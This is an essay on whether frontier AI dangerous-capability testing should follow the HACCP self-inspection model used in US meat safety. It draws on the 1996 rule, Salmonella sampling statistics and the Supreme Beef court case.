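# Should frontier AI testing follow the self-inspection model of food safety?

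## What self-inspection means in food safety and in AI testing

In food safety, self-inspection means that the company that makes a food writes and runs the controls that keep it safe, while a government agency checks that those controls work. US meat and poultry plants have operated this way since the late 1990s under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), an agency of the US Department of Agriculture, checks the plants' controls.

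Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, do something that looks similar. Before releasing a model, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic tests whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network. For the most part, the developer designs and runs these tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, and interprets the results.

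Could developers keep running these tests while a regulator verifies them? Verifying here means checking that a company's own controls or tests work as the company says, which takes more than reading a summary but doesn't require redoing all the work. The answer depends largely on what a regulator can measure for itself and what it can do when the results are bad. Food inspectors have almost thirty years of experience taking their own measurements and acting on bad results.

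### How HACCP works

HACCP was first developed to keep astronauts' food safe. Around 1960 the food company Pillsbury joined NASA and the US Army's laboratories at Natick, Massachusetts, in making food for crewed spaceflight, where one case of food poisoning could endanger a mission. According to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, the team at first tested finished food and destroyed batch after batch when it found irregularities. Stier and Sperber (2009) explain in *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* that manufacturers had to test so much of the food to be sure it was safe that little remained to eat.

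A laboratory test uses up the portion it examines, so only a sample of the food can be tested. Suppose one portion in a hundred carries a pathogen and the test never errs. A random sample of 60 portions will still miss the pathogen with probability 0.99^60, or about 55%. The laboratory needs to test 299 portions to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and about 3,000 if only one portion in a thousand carries it.

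NASA already took a different approach to hardware. From 1963 the Apollo programme required its contractors to find and control every potential point of failure, under guidelines that drew on a military method called Failure Mode and Effects Analysis. Paul Lachance at NASA and Howard Bauman, Pillsbury's microbiologist, applied the same thinking to food. They looked for each point in production where a hazard could enter, worked out how to prevent or control it there, and monitored those points with frequent measurements. NASA also demanded meticulous records. The programme excluded foods that had no adequate control point, according to *HACCP is dead*, from the Institute of Food Technologists.

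Pillsbury presented the system publicly in 1971. That summer, botulism from canned soup killed two people. The canners themselves petitioned for regulation, and in 1973 low-acid canned food became the first product under HACCP rules. A federal rule extended HACCP to meat and poultry only in 1996, after an *E. coli* outbreak in 1993.

By then the method had seven principles. NACMCF, a committee that advises the federal food agencies, published the standard US statement of them in *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997). A company must analyse the hazards, determine the critical control points, set critical limits, monitor them, establish corrective actions, verify the system and keep records. The committee illustrates these steps with the example of frozen cooked beef patties.

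Raw ground beef can carry *Salmonella* or toxin-producing *E. coli*, and undercooked patties have caused outbreaks, so the plant's team lists these bacteria as a hazard. Cooking kills them, so the oven is a critical control point, a step at which control is essential to prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. The team then sets a critical limit, the measurable value that the step must meet. In the example, this is heat equivalent to 155°F (68°C) for 16 seconds. One plant might measure the temperature inside the patties as they leave the oven. Another might instead set limits on oven temperature, humidity, belt speed and patty thickness, once it has shown that those settings deliver the same heat. HACCP allows both plans, and its supporters like this flexibility.

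Suppose a worker's thermometer reads 151°F at 10:40 a.m., below the patty's limit. FSIS's *HACCP Seven Principles* (2016), a training text for inspectors, lists four things the plant must then do: eliminate the cause, confirm that the step is back under control, take measures to prevent a recurrence, and make sure that no affected product ships. The worker also records the reading at the time of the observation. The entry needs the actual temperature, not just "temperature low", along with the date, the time, and the worker's initials.

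That leaves verification, which covers two checks. The first is whether people follow the plan, so a supervisor reviews the temperature log or watches a worker take a reading. The second, called validation, is whether the plan would control the hazard if everyone followed it perfectly. For example, the plant checks that the specified heat kills enough bacteria and that the oven delivers it to every patty. A plant can pass the first check and fail the second. NACMCF warns that if the team overlooks a hazard at the start, the plan will be ineffective "regardless of how well it is followed."

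Laboratory tests on finished patties play only a small part. Results come too slowly to guide production, and testing enough samples is seldom practical, as the arithmetic above shows. NACMCF still gives these tests a role in confirming that the whole system is working.

### Who does what in a meat plant

People use the word "inspection" for several jobs, four of which should be distinguished. The first is control, which the company does by writing the hazard analysis, choosing the limits, taking the readings and fixing the failures. The second is oversight by a government inspector on site, who watches the work and reads the records but does not run the process. The third is laboratory testing of product samples, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on the company's logs. The fourth is stopping production, which some authority must have the power to do. In US meat inspection, the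 Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) has that power because a plant needs the federal mark of inspection to sell meat across state lines, and FSIS can withhold it.

FSIS employs the inspectors, runs laboratories and has the power to stop production, but elsewhere these functions are not always combined. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares AI governance with older regimes, discusses the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's open-source testing software survived a change of name and a narrower mandate, but the paper concludes that tools give only partial protection when the institution behind them has no authority to act on the findings. A meat plant's laboratory would have the same limitation if nobody could stop production in response to its results.

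Federal regulations list what FSIS may do to verify a plant's HACCP plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agency verification* (1996), which is section 417.8 of title 9, verification may include:

- reviewing the HACCP plan
- reviewing the records from critical control points
- reviewing corrective actions and determining whether they were adequate
- reviewing the critical limits
- reviewing other records that pertain to the plan or system
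- directly observing or measuring at a critical control point
- collecting and analysing samples to determine that the product meets safety standards
- making on-site observations and reviewing records

The section says "may" and sets no minimum frequency for any of these. An inspector could do the first five at a desk with the plant's paperwork. Only direct measurement and sampling give FSIS its own numbers to compare with the company's, because they allow an inspector to put a government thermometer into the patty or send the patty to a government laboratory.

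### A dangerous-capability evaluation, step by step

AI developers set out their approach to testing in published policies, usually called safety frameworks, that state which capabilities require which safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The details vary a good deal, but evaluations typically have a similar structure, which a simplified example from biology shows.

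A frontier AI framework starts with a threat, such as a person with only basic scientific training using the model to make a known biological weapon. Most of the frameworks include some version of this threat, along with cyberattacks. Many add the automation of AI research, and fewer cover large-scale manipulation. Developers partly choose which threats to list, because the field has no settled hazard analysis. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, concedes that it is currently unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify.

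Testers can't test the threat directly, since that would mean asking novices to build a weapon. They might instead recruit volunteers with basic laboratory training and ask each to plan a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Half of the volunteers get the model and the internet, while the rest get only the internet. Researchers call this an uplift trial, and Anthropic used such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

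The testers then try to draw out the most that the model can do, which is called elicitation. They may use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, connect it to search tools, coach the volunteers in how to question it and give them plenty of time. If the testers skimp on any of this, the model will seem less capable than a determined criminal would later find it. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison address this risk.

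Suppose experts grade the plans without knowing which volunteers had the model. Those with the model average 62 points out of 100 and the others average 41, so the score is a gain of 21 points.

A score means little until someone compares it with a threshold. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR reviewed, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Because this threshold is not a number, someone at the company has to judge whether 21 points on a harmless task amounts to meaningful help with a harmful one. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks, which makes the comparison more mechanical, but the chosen number may not reflect the danger.

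The last step is to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the same framework, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development.

With the invented readings from both examples, the two chains line up as follows.

| | Cooked beef patties | AI model |
|---|---|---|
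| What could go wrong | *Salmonella* or toxin-producing *E. coli* survives in the meat | A novice uses the model to make a known biological weapon |
| Where the company checks | The cooking step | A stand-in task in laboratory planning |
| What the reading relies on | A calibrated thermometer and a trained worker | Elicitation |
| Reading | 151°F | A gain of 21 points over the internet alone |
| Limit | At least 155°F for 16 seconds | "Meaningful" assistance to novices |
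| Who chooses the limit | The plant, with scientific support | The developer, in its safety framework |
| Response to a bad reading | Hold the product, fix the cause, prevent a recurrence | Hold the release until safeguards reduce the risk |
| Record | Log entry with figure, time and initials | Test logs and the developer's report |

### Who has made the comparison before

Writers on AI policy mention food safety fairly often but seldom discuss it at length. Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to model frontier AI testing on HACCP.

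The closest attempt is *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, which compares frontier AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. It mentions HACCP plans as one tool food manufacturers use. Its main finding, from late 2024, is that governments in all four industries define the acceptable level of risk and companies must prove that they meet it, whereas AI companies were defining the level themselves. The paper calls this an inversion of good practice. The contrast is less clear for meat than the paper suggests, because a meat plant also chooses its own critical limits, although it has to support them with regulations, guidelines or scientific evidence, and an inspector can challenge them.

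*Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) uses Canada's food inspection regime as one of four cases for thinking about AI audits. It cites HACCP as an example of a standard that auditors check against, but focuses mostly on whether there are enough competent auditors and whether competition among them lowers quality.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make a more theoretical case for a similar approach. They want governments to require AI firms to manage their own risks under continuing human oversight, rather than to prescribe fixed designs or results. They argue that regulators know less than developers do, and that the technology is too varied and changes too fast for rigid rules. They also doubt that uniform performance tests will suit general-purpose models. If they are right, AI testing is unlikely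 to have an equivalent of food safety's 155°F threshold. This approach is called management-based regulation, and HACCP is another example of it. Coglianese and Lazer's earlier article analysing the approach, *Management-Based Regulation*, used food safety as one of its three case-study areas.

Most other authors draw on different industries. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* uses drug approval. *Beyond Training* (2026), on monitoring AI systems in use, draws on financial transactions, drug side effects and aviation incidents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than food supply chains do, but one of their main institutional proposals, a body to audit the auditors, comes from financial accounting. They also argue against self-inspection, saying that outsiders are right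 to distrust companies that check their own work, given how that has gone in other industries.

Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* compares today's AI developers to the Chicago meatpackers whom Upton Sinclair exposed in his 1906 novel *The Jungle*, and concludes that AI needs independent certifiers. Forum AI's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its history of meat safety also stops in 1906, with outside inspection as the remedy, and omits the decision ninety years later to have plants write their own safety plans.

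## The 1996 rule that made meat plants write their own safety plans

For most of the ninety years between *The Jungle* and the HACCP rule, federal meat inspectors worked by sight, smell and touch. They could condemn a diseased animal or a carcass smeared with manure, but they could not detect *Salmonella*, because a carcass that carries it looks and smells like any other.

FSIS conceded this in the preamble to the new rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), where it estimated that bacteria on meat and poultry caused as many as 5 million illnesses and 4,000 deaths a year. Cooked and ready-to-eat products already had to meet standards for harmful bacteria, but raw products generally did not.

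The old system also made it unclear who was responsible for safety. FSIS dictated cooking times and temperatures for many products and approved blueprints and equipment before a plant could use them. Some plants came to assume they could sell whatever the inspector had not objected to. Since inspectors couldn't see bacteria, it was possible that no one took responsibility for controlling them.

### The 1993 outbreak and the ban on one bacterium

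On 13 January 1993 a doctor in Washington State reported a cluster of children with haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a form of kidney failure that can follow infection with the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7. Within four days investigators had compared 16 early patients with healthy neighbours and linked the illness to the restaurant chain Jack in the Box. A recall of its hamburger patties began the next day.

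CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections from Hamburgers* reports 477 cases in Washington State. Half of the patients were under eight, 144 were hospitalized, 30 developed the kidney syndrome and three died. A child in California also died, and laboratories confirmed more than 500 infections across four states. The recall recovered about 273,000 patties, a fifth of those suspected of contamination. Investigators identified six slaughter plants as likely sources of the meat but could not trace the contamination to any one of them.

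The restaurants had probably undercooked the patties, and the Food and Drug Administration responded by recommending that hamburgers be cooked to 155°F. Regulators had long relied on cooks to kill bacteria in raw meat. An appeals court had accepted that *Salmonella* did not make raw meat illegal to sell, since ordinary cooking kills it.

Michael Taylor, the new head of FSIS, broke with that approach for one bacterium. On 29 September 1994 he told a convention of meatpackers that the agency now considered raw ground beef containing *E. coli* O157:H7 adulterated, and so illegal to sell. According to Food Safety News' *Looking Back*, the audience applauded politely. In October FSIS began a programme to test 5,000 samples of ground beef from plants and shops.

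Meat and supermarket trade groups sued, arguing that the agency should have asked for public comment first, that other pathogens posed greater risks, and that contaminated beef harms only people who cook it improperly. In *Texas Food Industry Ass'n v. Espy*, a federal judge refused to halt the programme (Nowlin, 1994). He reasoned that many Americans think a rare or medium hamburger is properly cooked, and that *E. coli* O157:H7 can survive in one. The groups then dropped the case (Ramey, 1995). The legal status of *Salmonella* did not change, so a plant could still lawfully sell raw chicken that carried it.

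### What the rule asked of plants and of inspectors

FSIS proposed the HACCP rule in February 1995 and issued it in July 1996. It had four main parts:

- Every plant had to write and follow sanitation procedures.
- Every plant had to write and run a HACCP plan covering each of its products.
- Slaughter plants had to test carcasses for generic *E. coli*, mostly harmless gut bacteria that reveal contamination with faeces.
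- Slaughter plants and makers of raw ground meat had to meet a performance standard for *Salmonella*, a maximum share of positive samples.

The HACCP requirement took effect in January 1998 at plants with 500 or more employees, a year later at smaller plants, and in January 2000 at the smallest. According to Quality Assurance Magazine, the rule covered about 6,500 federally inspected plants and 2,550 state-inspected plants.

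FSIS's proposal was more prescriptive than the final rule. It would have required every slaughter plant to use at least one antimicrobial treatment and to cool red-meat carcasses at set rates. Commenters objected that a plant can't be responsible for designing its own controls if the government picks them, and FSIS dropped both requirements. The proposal would also have made plants test for *Salmonella* daily, but under the final rule FSIS ran those tests itself.

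The law still required government inspectors to examine every carcass. The rest of their work shifted towards verifying the plants' own controls, and special teams would regularly examine whether the safety plans were scientifically sound.

FSIS wrote that neither performance standards nor HACCP "is sufficient by itself". The 1996 rule combined the two, so anyone who cites it as a precedent for letting AI developers run their own tests is also citing a government limit that government laboratories checked. The laboratory work was substantial. *Reflecting on 25 Years of PR/HACCP*, an article by Connolly, a member of the agency's communications staff, reports that FSIS expected the rule to raise its scientists' workload by 261%.

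### Contamination fell, and illness is harder to read

FSIS defends the rule mainly with data on chicken. *Salmonella* contamination of broiler carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, and chicken caused 190,000 fewer *Salmonella* illnesses in 2000 than in 1995, according to agency figures that Food Processing's *Happy Birthday, HACCP* (2021) repeats. The illness estimate comes from two FSIS analysts, Michael Williams and Eric Ebel. Food Safety News (2012) noted that later improvements were much smaller.

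A researcher told Food Safety Magazine that about 50% of processed chickens were contaminated in the 1970s, 22% in the government's 1996 baseline survey and 10–11% some years after the rule. If the 1970s figure is roughly right, contamination more than halved before any plant had to write a HACCP plan, then halved again more quickly afterward.

In *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry* (2020), Williams, Ebel and colleagues analysed more than 650,000 FSIS samples from 2000 to 2018 and compared them with about 100,000 samples from shops. *Salmonella* became less common overall, but the size and direction of the change varied by product and period. They concluded that the data could not identify the causes. The samples have another weakness. According to WATTAgNet, a poultry industry outlet, an FSIS committee decided in 2012 that the agency's verification tests cannot be used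 to estimate how much raw product carries *Salmonella*.

The USDA Economic Research Service, which is in the same department as FSIS, accepts the estimate of 190,000 fewer illnesses by 2000 but sees little further effect. Ollinger and Bovay (2015) point out that the *Salmonella* standard for chicken slaughter plants stayed at a level based on contamination in the mid-1990s. Once most plants had met the standard, it gave them little reason to reduce contamination further.

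Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, tried to detect the rule's effect more directly. They took 27,790 *Salmonella*-related hospital stays among Medicare patients aged 65 or over, from 1991 to 2004, and fitted this model to the weekly rates:

log(rate) = β₀ + β₁ × (weeks before 1997) + β₂ × (weeks from 1997) + seasonal terms

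The seasonal terms account for the yearly summer peak, leaving one slope for the period before the rule (β₁) and another for after it (β₂). If the rule had sped up the decline, β₂ would be more negative than β₁. Nationally, both slopes were −0.0009 a week, a fall of about 4.6% a year (p = 0.92 for the difference).

This is the best available test of the rule's effect on illness, but it is not a strong one. The hospital records cover *Salmonella* from every source, so a rise in illness from other foods could hide an improvement in meat. The break in the model also comes a year before the first plants needed HACCP plans. The study has no comparison group, so, as the researchers acknowledge, hospital stays might have risen without the rule. A single national rule also can't easily explain the regional results. On the Pacific coast the annual decline steepened from about 1% to 11%, while in the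 region that includes Alabama and Tennessee a decline of more than 8% a year stopped.

Still, the flat national result is hard to reconcile with the agency's estimate. A drop of 190,000 illnesses is roughly a seventh of the 1.4 million *Salmonella* infections that Chui and colleagues give as the annual US total. A drop that large should have lowered the national figure somewhat unless something else got worse at the same time. That may have happened, because infections with one common type, *Salmonella* Enteritidis, rose after the rule even as another type declined.

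The early figures for *E. coli* O157:H7 are nearly useless as a trend, because recorded cases would have risen even if the disease had not. Laboratories tested more patients for it after 1993, and it became a nationally notifiable infection in 1994 (Rangel, Sparling and colleagues, 2005, *Epidemiology of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Outbreaks, United States, 1982–2002*). The comparison is more meaningful from 1997, and the rate of *E. coli* illness fell by nearly 50% from that year, according to the CDC figure in Food Safety News' account of the ban.

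Rougher evidence comes from the caseload of Bill Marler, a lawyer who has represented victims since the Jack in the Box outbreak. *E. coli* cases from hamburger brought in at least 95% of his firm's revenue until 2002. In *Hamburger E. coli was 95 percent of my practice* (Marler, 2026), he recalls a significant ground-beef outbreak every spring or summer until then, and says such cases have since shrunk to almost nothing. He credits both the work of food safety professionals and the millions that the industry spent on controls.

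Much else changed during the 1990s. The Clinton administration hired more meat inspectors, required safe-handling labels on raw meat and improved recall notices. *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide* describes how Jack in the Box hired a food safety expert and adopted HACCP itself. The company also helped Texas American, one of its beef suppliers, develop a pathogen-testing programme, which the USDA Economic Research Service examined as a case study. An industry scientist quoted by The National Provisioner credited the decline in *Salmonella* to several measures, including antimicrobial agents in the water that chills carcasses.

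Some of these explanations are compatible with the HACCP explanation. FSIS expected plants to choose antimicrobial treatments to meet its standard, so the rule may have worked partly by leading plants to adopt new technology. Jack in the Box's own programme is a separate explanation, because the company had just been through the outbreak and had reason enough to act without a rule.

### Does banning a pathogen work better than reducing it?

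Illness from *E. coli* O157 fell while illness from *Salmonella* fell little, possibly because the law banned *E. coli* O157 outright but plants only had to keep *Salmonella* below a certain rate. Slides that FSIS (2020) published from a public meeting report little progress on *Salmonella* in twenty years. They give estimates of 1 million *Salmonella* illnesses a year from food eaten in the US, compared with 63,000 from *E. coli* O157.

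HACCP alone can't explain the difference, because beef plants and chicken plants both had to adopt it. The ban on *E. coli* O157:H7 also gives companies a strong reason to keep the bacterium out of ground beef, because they can't sell a batch as raw meat if they find it there. A chicken plant could ship a *Salmonella*-positive bird and still meet its standard, and a court later weakened the government's power to enforce that standard. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2015), an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, FSIS greatly increased its testing after the *E. coli* ban and the industry invested heavily for a decade.

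The timing fits less well. According to Marler, the yearly outbreaks continued for eight years after the ban, and by 2002 every plant also had a HACCP plan. The ban may have worked only once plants had those plans or the new equipment.

*Salmonella* was also harder to reduce through a meat rule. Chicken and turkey cause only about a quarter of US *Salmonella* illness, so even perfectly clean poultry would not have prevented most of it. The Consumer Federation of America's *Taking Salmonella Seriously* (2018) points out that the first poultry standards covered whole carcasses, although most people buy parts. FSIS set standards for parts only after a large outbreak linked to the producer Foster Farms. Contamination of chicken parts then fell by 75%, far more than the agency had predicted, so large reductions are possible without a ban. The standard may not be the only cause, however. Food Safety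 Magazine reports that FSIS itself suspects others, such as stricter demands from retailers.

The ban probably helped with *E. coli*, but it is impossible to tell how much by comparing two pathogens that differ in so many other ways. Banning *Salmonella* in chicken would be a better test, but the government has barely tried it. In April 2024 the Department of Agriculture issued a rule that treats *Salmonella* above certain levels as an adulterant in frozen breaded and stuffed raw chicken, as Fortune (2024) reported. A broader proposal for raw poultry followed that August, but the Trump administration withdrew it in April 2025, according to Food Safety Magazine's *A Look Back at the History of HACCP Validation and Verification Guidance*.

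### A better use of inspectors, or a way to need fewer

FSIS argues that plants know their own processes and should answer for them, which frees inspectors to concentrate on the greatest risks. John Linville, who ran inspection at an Alabama poultry plant when the rule took effect, told Connolly that "letting the system work" was hard for inspectors to accept at first. He now directs policy development at FSIS and finds it hard to imagine going back. Linville is defending his own agency in its own publication, but he has worked under both systems.

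Food Processing's anniversary column, however, argues that HACCP appealed to politicians who wanted to save money and cut regulation. It says the government did both by reducing the number of inspectors, "in effect, telling processors to inspect themselves." The column also doubts that anyone can now separate HACCP's contribution from that of the wider attention to food safety after 1993.

Many people who commented on the proposed rule already expected the number of inspectors to fall, and about 2,000 insisted that HACCP must not replace the inspection of each carcass. FSIS answered that HACCP would make inspection more effective. But in the same document, it promised fewer inspection tasks and a review of carcass inspection in search of "a more productive use of resources", so the commenters had some reason to worry.

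The column gives no staffing figures to show that the rule caused cuts, and the Clinton administration's hiring and the growth in laboratory work suggest that the government was not simply withdrawing. The critics have a stronger case that the system depends on having people to verify it. FSIS inspectors now have to verify HACCP programmes at more than 7,100 plants, and Food Safety Magazine warned at the end of 2025 that job cuts and resignations across federal agencies that year threatened this work.

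## Salmonella sampling and the Supreme Beef case

Under the 1996 rule, if a plant kept failing the government's *Salmonella* tests on a raw product, FSIS would suspend inspection of that product and the plant could no longer sell it. The tests that counted toward suspension began along with HACCP in January 1998. By the end of 2001 the courts had removed the penalty for failing them, at least for meat.

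### How the standard worked

To set each standard, FSIS surveyed a type of raw product nationwide and calculated what share of samples contained *Salmonella*. That baseline became the maximum for every plant. The maximum was 1% for steers and heifers, 7.5% for ground beef, 20% for broiler chickens and 49.9% for ground turkey, so a ground turkey plant could meet the standard even if nearly half of its samples contained *Salmonella*. FSIS acknowledged that it had not based these figures on a risk assessment, and said that nobody yet had a scientific basis for setting a safe level. It chose the baseline because many plants already met it, which suggested that the others could too. It planned to lower the standards as the industry improved.

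FSIS estimated a plant's true Salmonella rate by testing a set of samples from different days. A ground beef plant passed if at most 5 of 53 samples were positive, and a broiler plant passed if at most 12 of 51 were. A single positive did not make the batch illegal, because FSIS used the set to judge the plant's controls.

According to FSIS (1997), a plant that failed one sample set for a product had to take immediate action, and FSIS would normally schedule a second set within 60 days. After a second failure, the plant also had to reassess its HACCP plan for that product. After a third, FSIS would suspend inspection of the product until the plant gave satisfactory written assurances about what it had corrected. A plant that passed a follow-up set went back into the pool for random testing.

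### Two kinds of error

A set of samples can mislead in two ways. It can fail a plant that meets the standard, or pass a plant that does not. Suppose that each sample has the same probability *p* of testing positive, independently of the rest. The chance of passing is then the chance of getting 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 positives:

P(pass) = Σ C(53, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(53 − k), for k from 0 to 5

C(53, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 53 samples are positive. A plant exactly at the standard has p = 0.075 and can expect about four positives per set. Its chance of getting none is 0.925^53, or 1.6%. Its chance of getting exactly one is 53 × 0.075 × 0.925^52, or 6.9%. The chances of two, three, four and five positives are 14.5%, 20.0%, 20.3% and 16.1%, so the chance of five or fewer is about 80%, the figure FSIS aimed for. If the plant's true rate is twice as high (p = 0.15), the chance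 of five or fewer drops to about 17%.

| True share of positive samples | Chance of passing one set | Chance of failing three sets in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75% (half the standard) | 99% | about 3 in a million |
| 7.5% (at the standard) | 80% | 0.9% |
| 15% (twice the standard) | 17% | 56% |
| 22.5% (three times the standard) | 1% | 96% |

A plant exactly at the standard fails one set in five by chance. Requiring three failures in a row protects such plants but also makes the system lenient towards worse ones. A plant with twice the permitted rate of Salmonella has a 44% chance of passing at least one of three sets.

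Changing the permitted number of positives reduces one error but increases the other. If FSIS had allowed 7 positives instead of 5, a plant at the standard would pass 96% of the time, but a plant at twice the standard would pass 45% of the time. Reducing both errors takes more samples and more money. FSIS expected its *Salmonella* testing to cost about $2 million a year. A regulator that repeats a sample of an AI developer's tests will face the same tradeoff.

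The formula is also somewhat idealised. Contamination comes in clusters, as when one bad shipment produces several positives in a week, so real results will vary more than the table implies.

### Three rounds of tests at one Texas plant

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that bought beef from slaughterhouses and ground it, adopted a HACCP plan in June 1998. FSIS began testing the company's product that November. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes what happened next in its opinion in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001).

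In the first set, 25 of 53 samples (47%) contained *Salmonella*. FSIS issued a noncompliance record, an inspector's written finding that a plant broke a requirement. Supreme described the measures it had taken and asked for more time, which it got. In the second set, which began in April 1999, 11 of 53 samples (20.8%) were positive. That was a large improvement, but a plant at the standard would get 11 or more positives only about once in 600 sets.

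Supreme appealed the second result. It had run its own tests on companion samples and found a rate of 7.5%, which would have been a pass. FSIS rejected the appeal, and under the rule the government's results were the ones that counted. If both laboratories had tested 53 samples drawn at random from the same meat, their results would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time, so the gap does not prove that either made a mistake.

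FSIS agreed to delay the third set because Supreme had promised to install a supply of 180°F water on its boning and trimming lines. It withdrew the extension after learning that the company was only considering the installation. Testing resumed in late August, and within five weeks FSIS told Supreme that it would fail again. In October, FSIS gave the company six days to show that its controls were adequate. Supreme promised to meet the standard within 180 days but didn't say specifically how, so FSIS decided to suspend inspection.

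On the day the inspectors were due to leave, Supreme sued the Department of Agriculture. A district judge ordered the inspectors to stay during the case, and in May 2000 ruled that the department had no authority to issue the standard. Nearly a year had passed between the first test and the attempted suspension, and the plant had been free to sell its beef throughout.

Supreme gained little from its victory and filed for bankruptcy in September 2000. The Dallas Observer's *Sour Victory* attributes the bankruptcy to Supreme's decision to fight the standard. The case continued partly because the appeals court let the National Meat Association, a trade group, join on Supreme's side.

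### Why a failed standard did not prove insanitary conditions

Under federal law, meat is adulterated if a plant prepares, packs or holds it under insanitary conditions "whereby it may have been rendered injurious to health." The 1996 rule treated a third failed set as proof that a plant had not maintained sanitary conditions. A commenter had objected to this step while FSIS was writing the rule, pointing out that the agency was not claiming that *Salmonella* made any particular batch adulterated and calling its reliance on a "sanitation theory" legally flawed. FSIS answered that inspectors may pass only meat they have positively found not to be adulterated, so it could withhold the mark of inspection without proving that the meat was adulterated.

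The Fifth Circuit rejected the standard in December 2001, mainly because of the word "rendered". Higginbotham took it to mean that something must happen to the meat inside the plant to make it harmful. Supreme had always argued that its suppliers' beef trimmings arrived contaminated. The government did not dispute this, but replied that it could regulate the *Salmonella* in incoming meat and that a plant should match its controls to the meat it buys. The court held that the law gave the government no such power over raw materials.

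The government and consumer groups also argued that grinding spreads bacteria from contaminated meat to clean meat, so there was no real distinction between contamination that arrives with the trimmings and contamination that happens in the plant. The court rejected this argument for two reasons. First, FSIS tested only the finished beef, and without a measurement of the incoming meat, nobody could tell how much contamination the plant had added. Second, the government itself agreed that *Salmonella* did not make raw meat adulterated, because ordinary cooking kills it, so spreading it around the plant could not count as making the meat injurious to health.

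The government might have argued that *Salmonella* was a sign of a worse pathogen, such as *E. coli* O157:H7, but it had claimed only that measures against *Salmonella* should also work against other pathogens. The court noted that the stronger claim would have been risky, because if *Salmonella* indicated the presence of a banned pathogen, any meat containing *Salmonella* might be illegal to sell.

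The court did not find fault with the laboratory work or the sampling plan, and a plant that meets a 7.5% standard would almost never get 25 positives out of 53 by chance. But the result could not show whether the plant or its suppliers were to blame.

A grinder can do little to remove *Salmonella* from the meat it receives, but it can choose what it buys. A National Meat Association spokesman said of the bacteria, "There is nothing a grinder could do to remove it," as quoted in Animal People's *USDA can't close dirty meatpackers, court rules* (2001). That is roughly true, since hot washes and acid sprays work on the surface of whole carcasses. However, FSIS had suggested in 1996 that grinders write *Salmonella* limits into their supply contracts. After the district court's ruling, Secretary of Agriculture Dan Glickman pointed out that virtually all plants had met the standards (Glickman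 (2000), in *Statement by Secretary of Agriculture Dan Glickman on Supreme Beef Decision*). If so, a grinding business could stay within the limit. The government had the better policy argument, because buying cleaner meat protects customers just as well as cleaning a plant, but Congress had written the law around conditions in the plant.

### The enforcement power that remained

The ruling left HACCP in place. FSIS could keep testing for *Salmonella*, but it could no longer close a meat plant solely for exceeding the standard, as CIDRAP's *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported. To suspend inspection, it needed other evidence, such as filthy equipment or an inadequate HACCP plan. It could still require treatments inside a plant. The court distinguished an earlier case that had upheld a rule requiring processors to heat smoked fish to guard against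 botulism, because heating happens in the plant even if the bacteria came in with the fish.

The poultry standards were in a separate regulation, which the court's order did not mention. But the poultry law has a similar definition of adulteration, so a chicken company could raise the same argument.

The Consumer Federation of America regards the case as a serious blow to the agency's authority to enforce its rules, but it did not end suspensions. USDA's *Secretary Rollins Announces New Plan to Bolster Meat and Poultry Safety* (2025) reports 103 enforcement actions by that July, either suspensions or notices of intended enforcement, 36% more than in the same period of 2024. These actions addressed recurring noncompliance, which inspectors have to document over time, whereas three sets of laboratory results were enough under the original standard.

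A law on AI testing could avoid this problem by stating what a regulator may do after a failed test, whatever caused the failure. Otherwise, a company that builds on another developer's model might argue, as Supreme Beef did about its meat, that the danger was already there when it received the model.

FSIS now relies partly on publicity. It places each poultry plant in one of three categories and posts the plants' names and categories. Plants that exceed the standard are in category 3. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) records a new posting on 5 June for carcasses, chicken parts and ground poultry. Supermarkets and restaurant chains can use the list to choose suppliers, but a category 3 plant may continue selling.

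FSIS (2020) also analysed a stricter standard for beef, which would allow at most 2 positives in 48 samples at plants that grind more than 50,000 pounds a day. By the binomial formula, a plant at the old 7.5% rate would pass only about 29% of the time. But a stricter standard doesn't restore the agency's power to act when a plant fails.

### The 2024 proposal and its withdrawal

In August 2024 FSIS proposed to treat poultry as adulterated if it contained more than certain levels of *Salmonella*. This would have avoided the question at the centre of *Supreme Beef*, because the government would not have had to show that the plant was insanitary or trace the source of the bacteria. FSIS had taken that approach to *E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef thirty years earlier.

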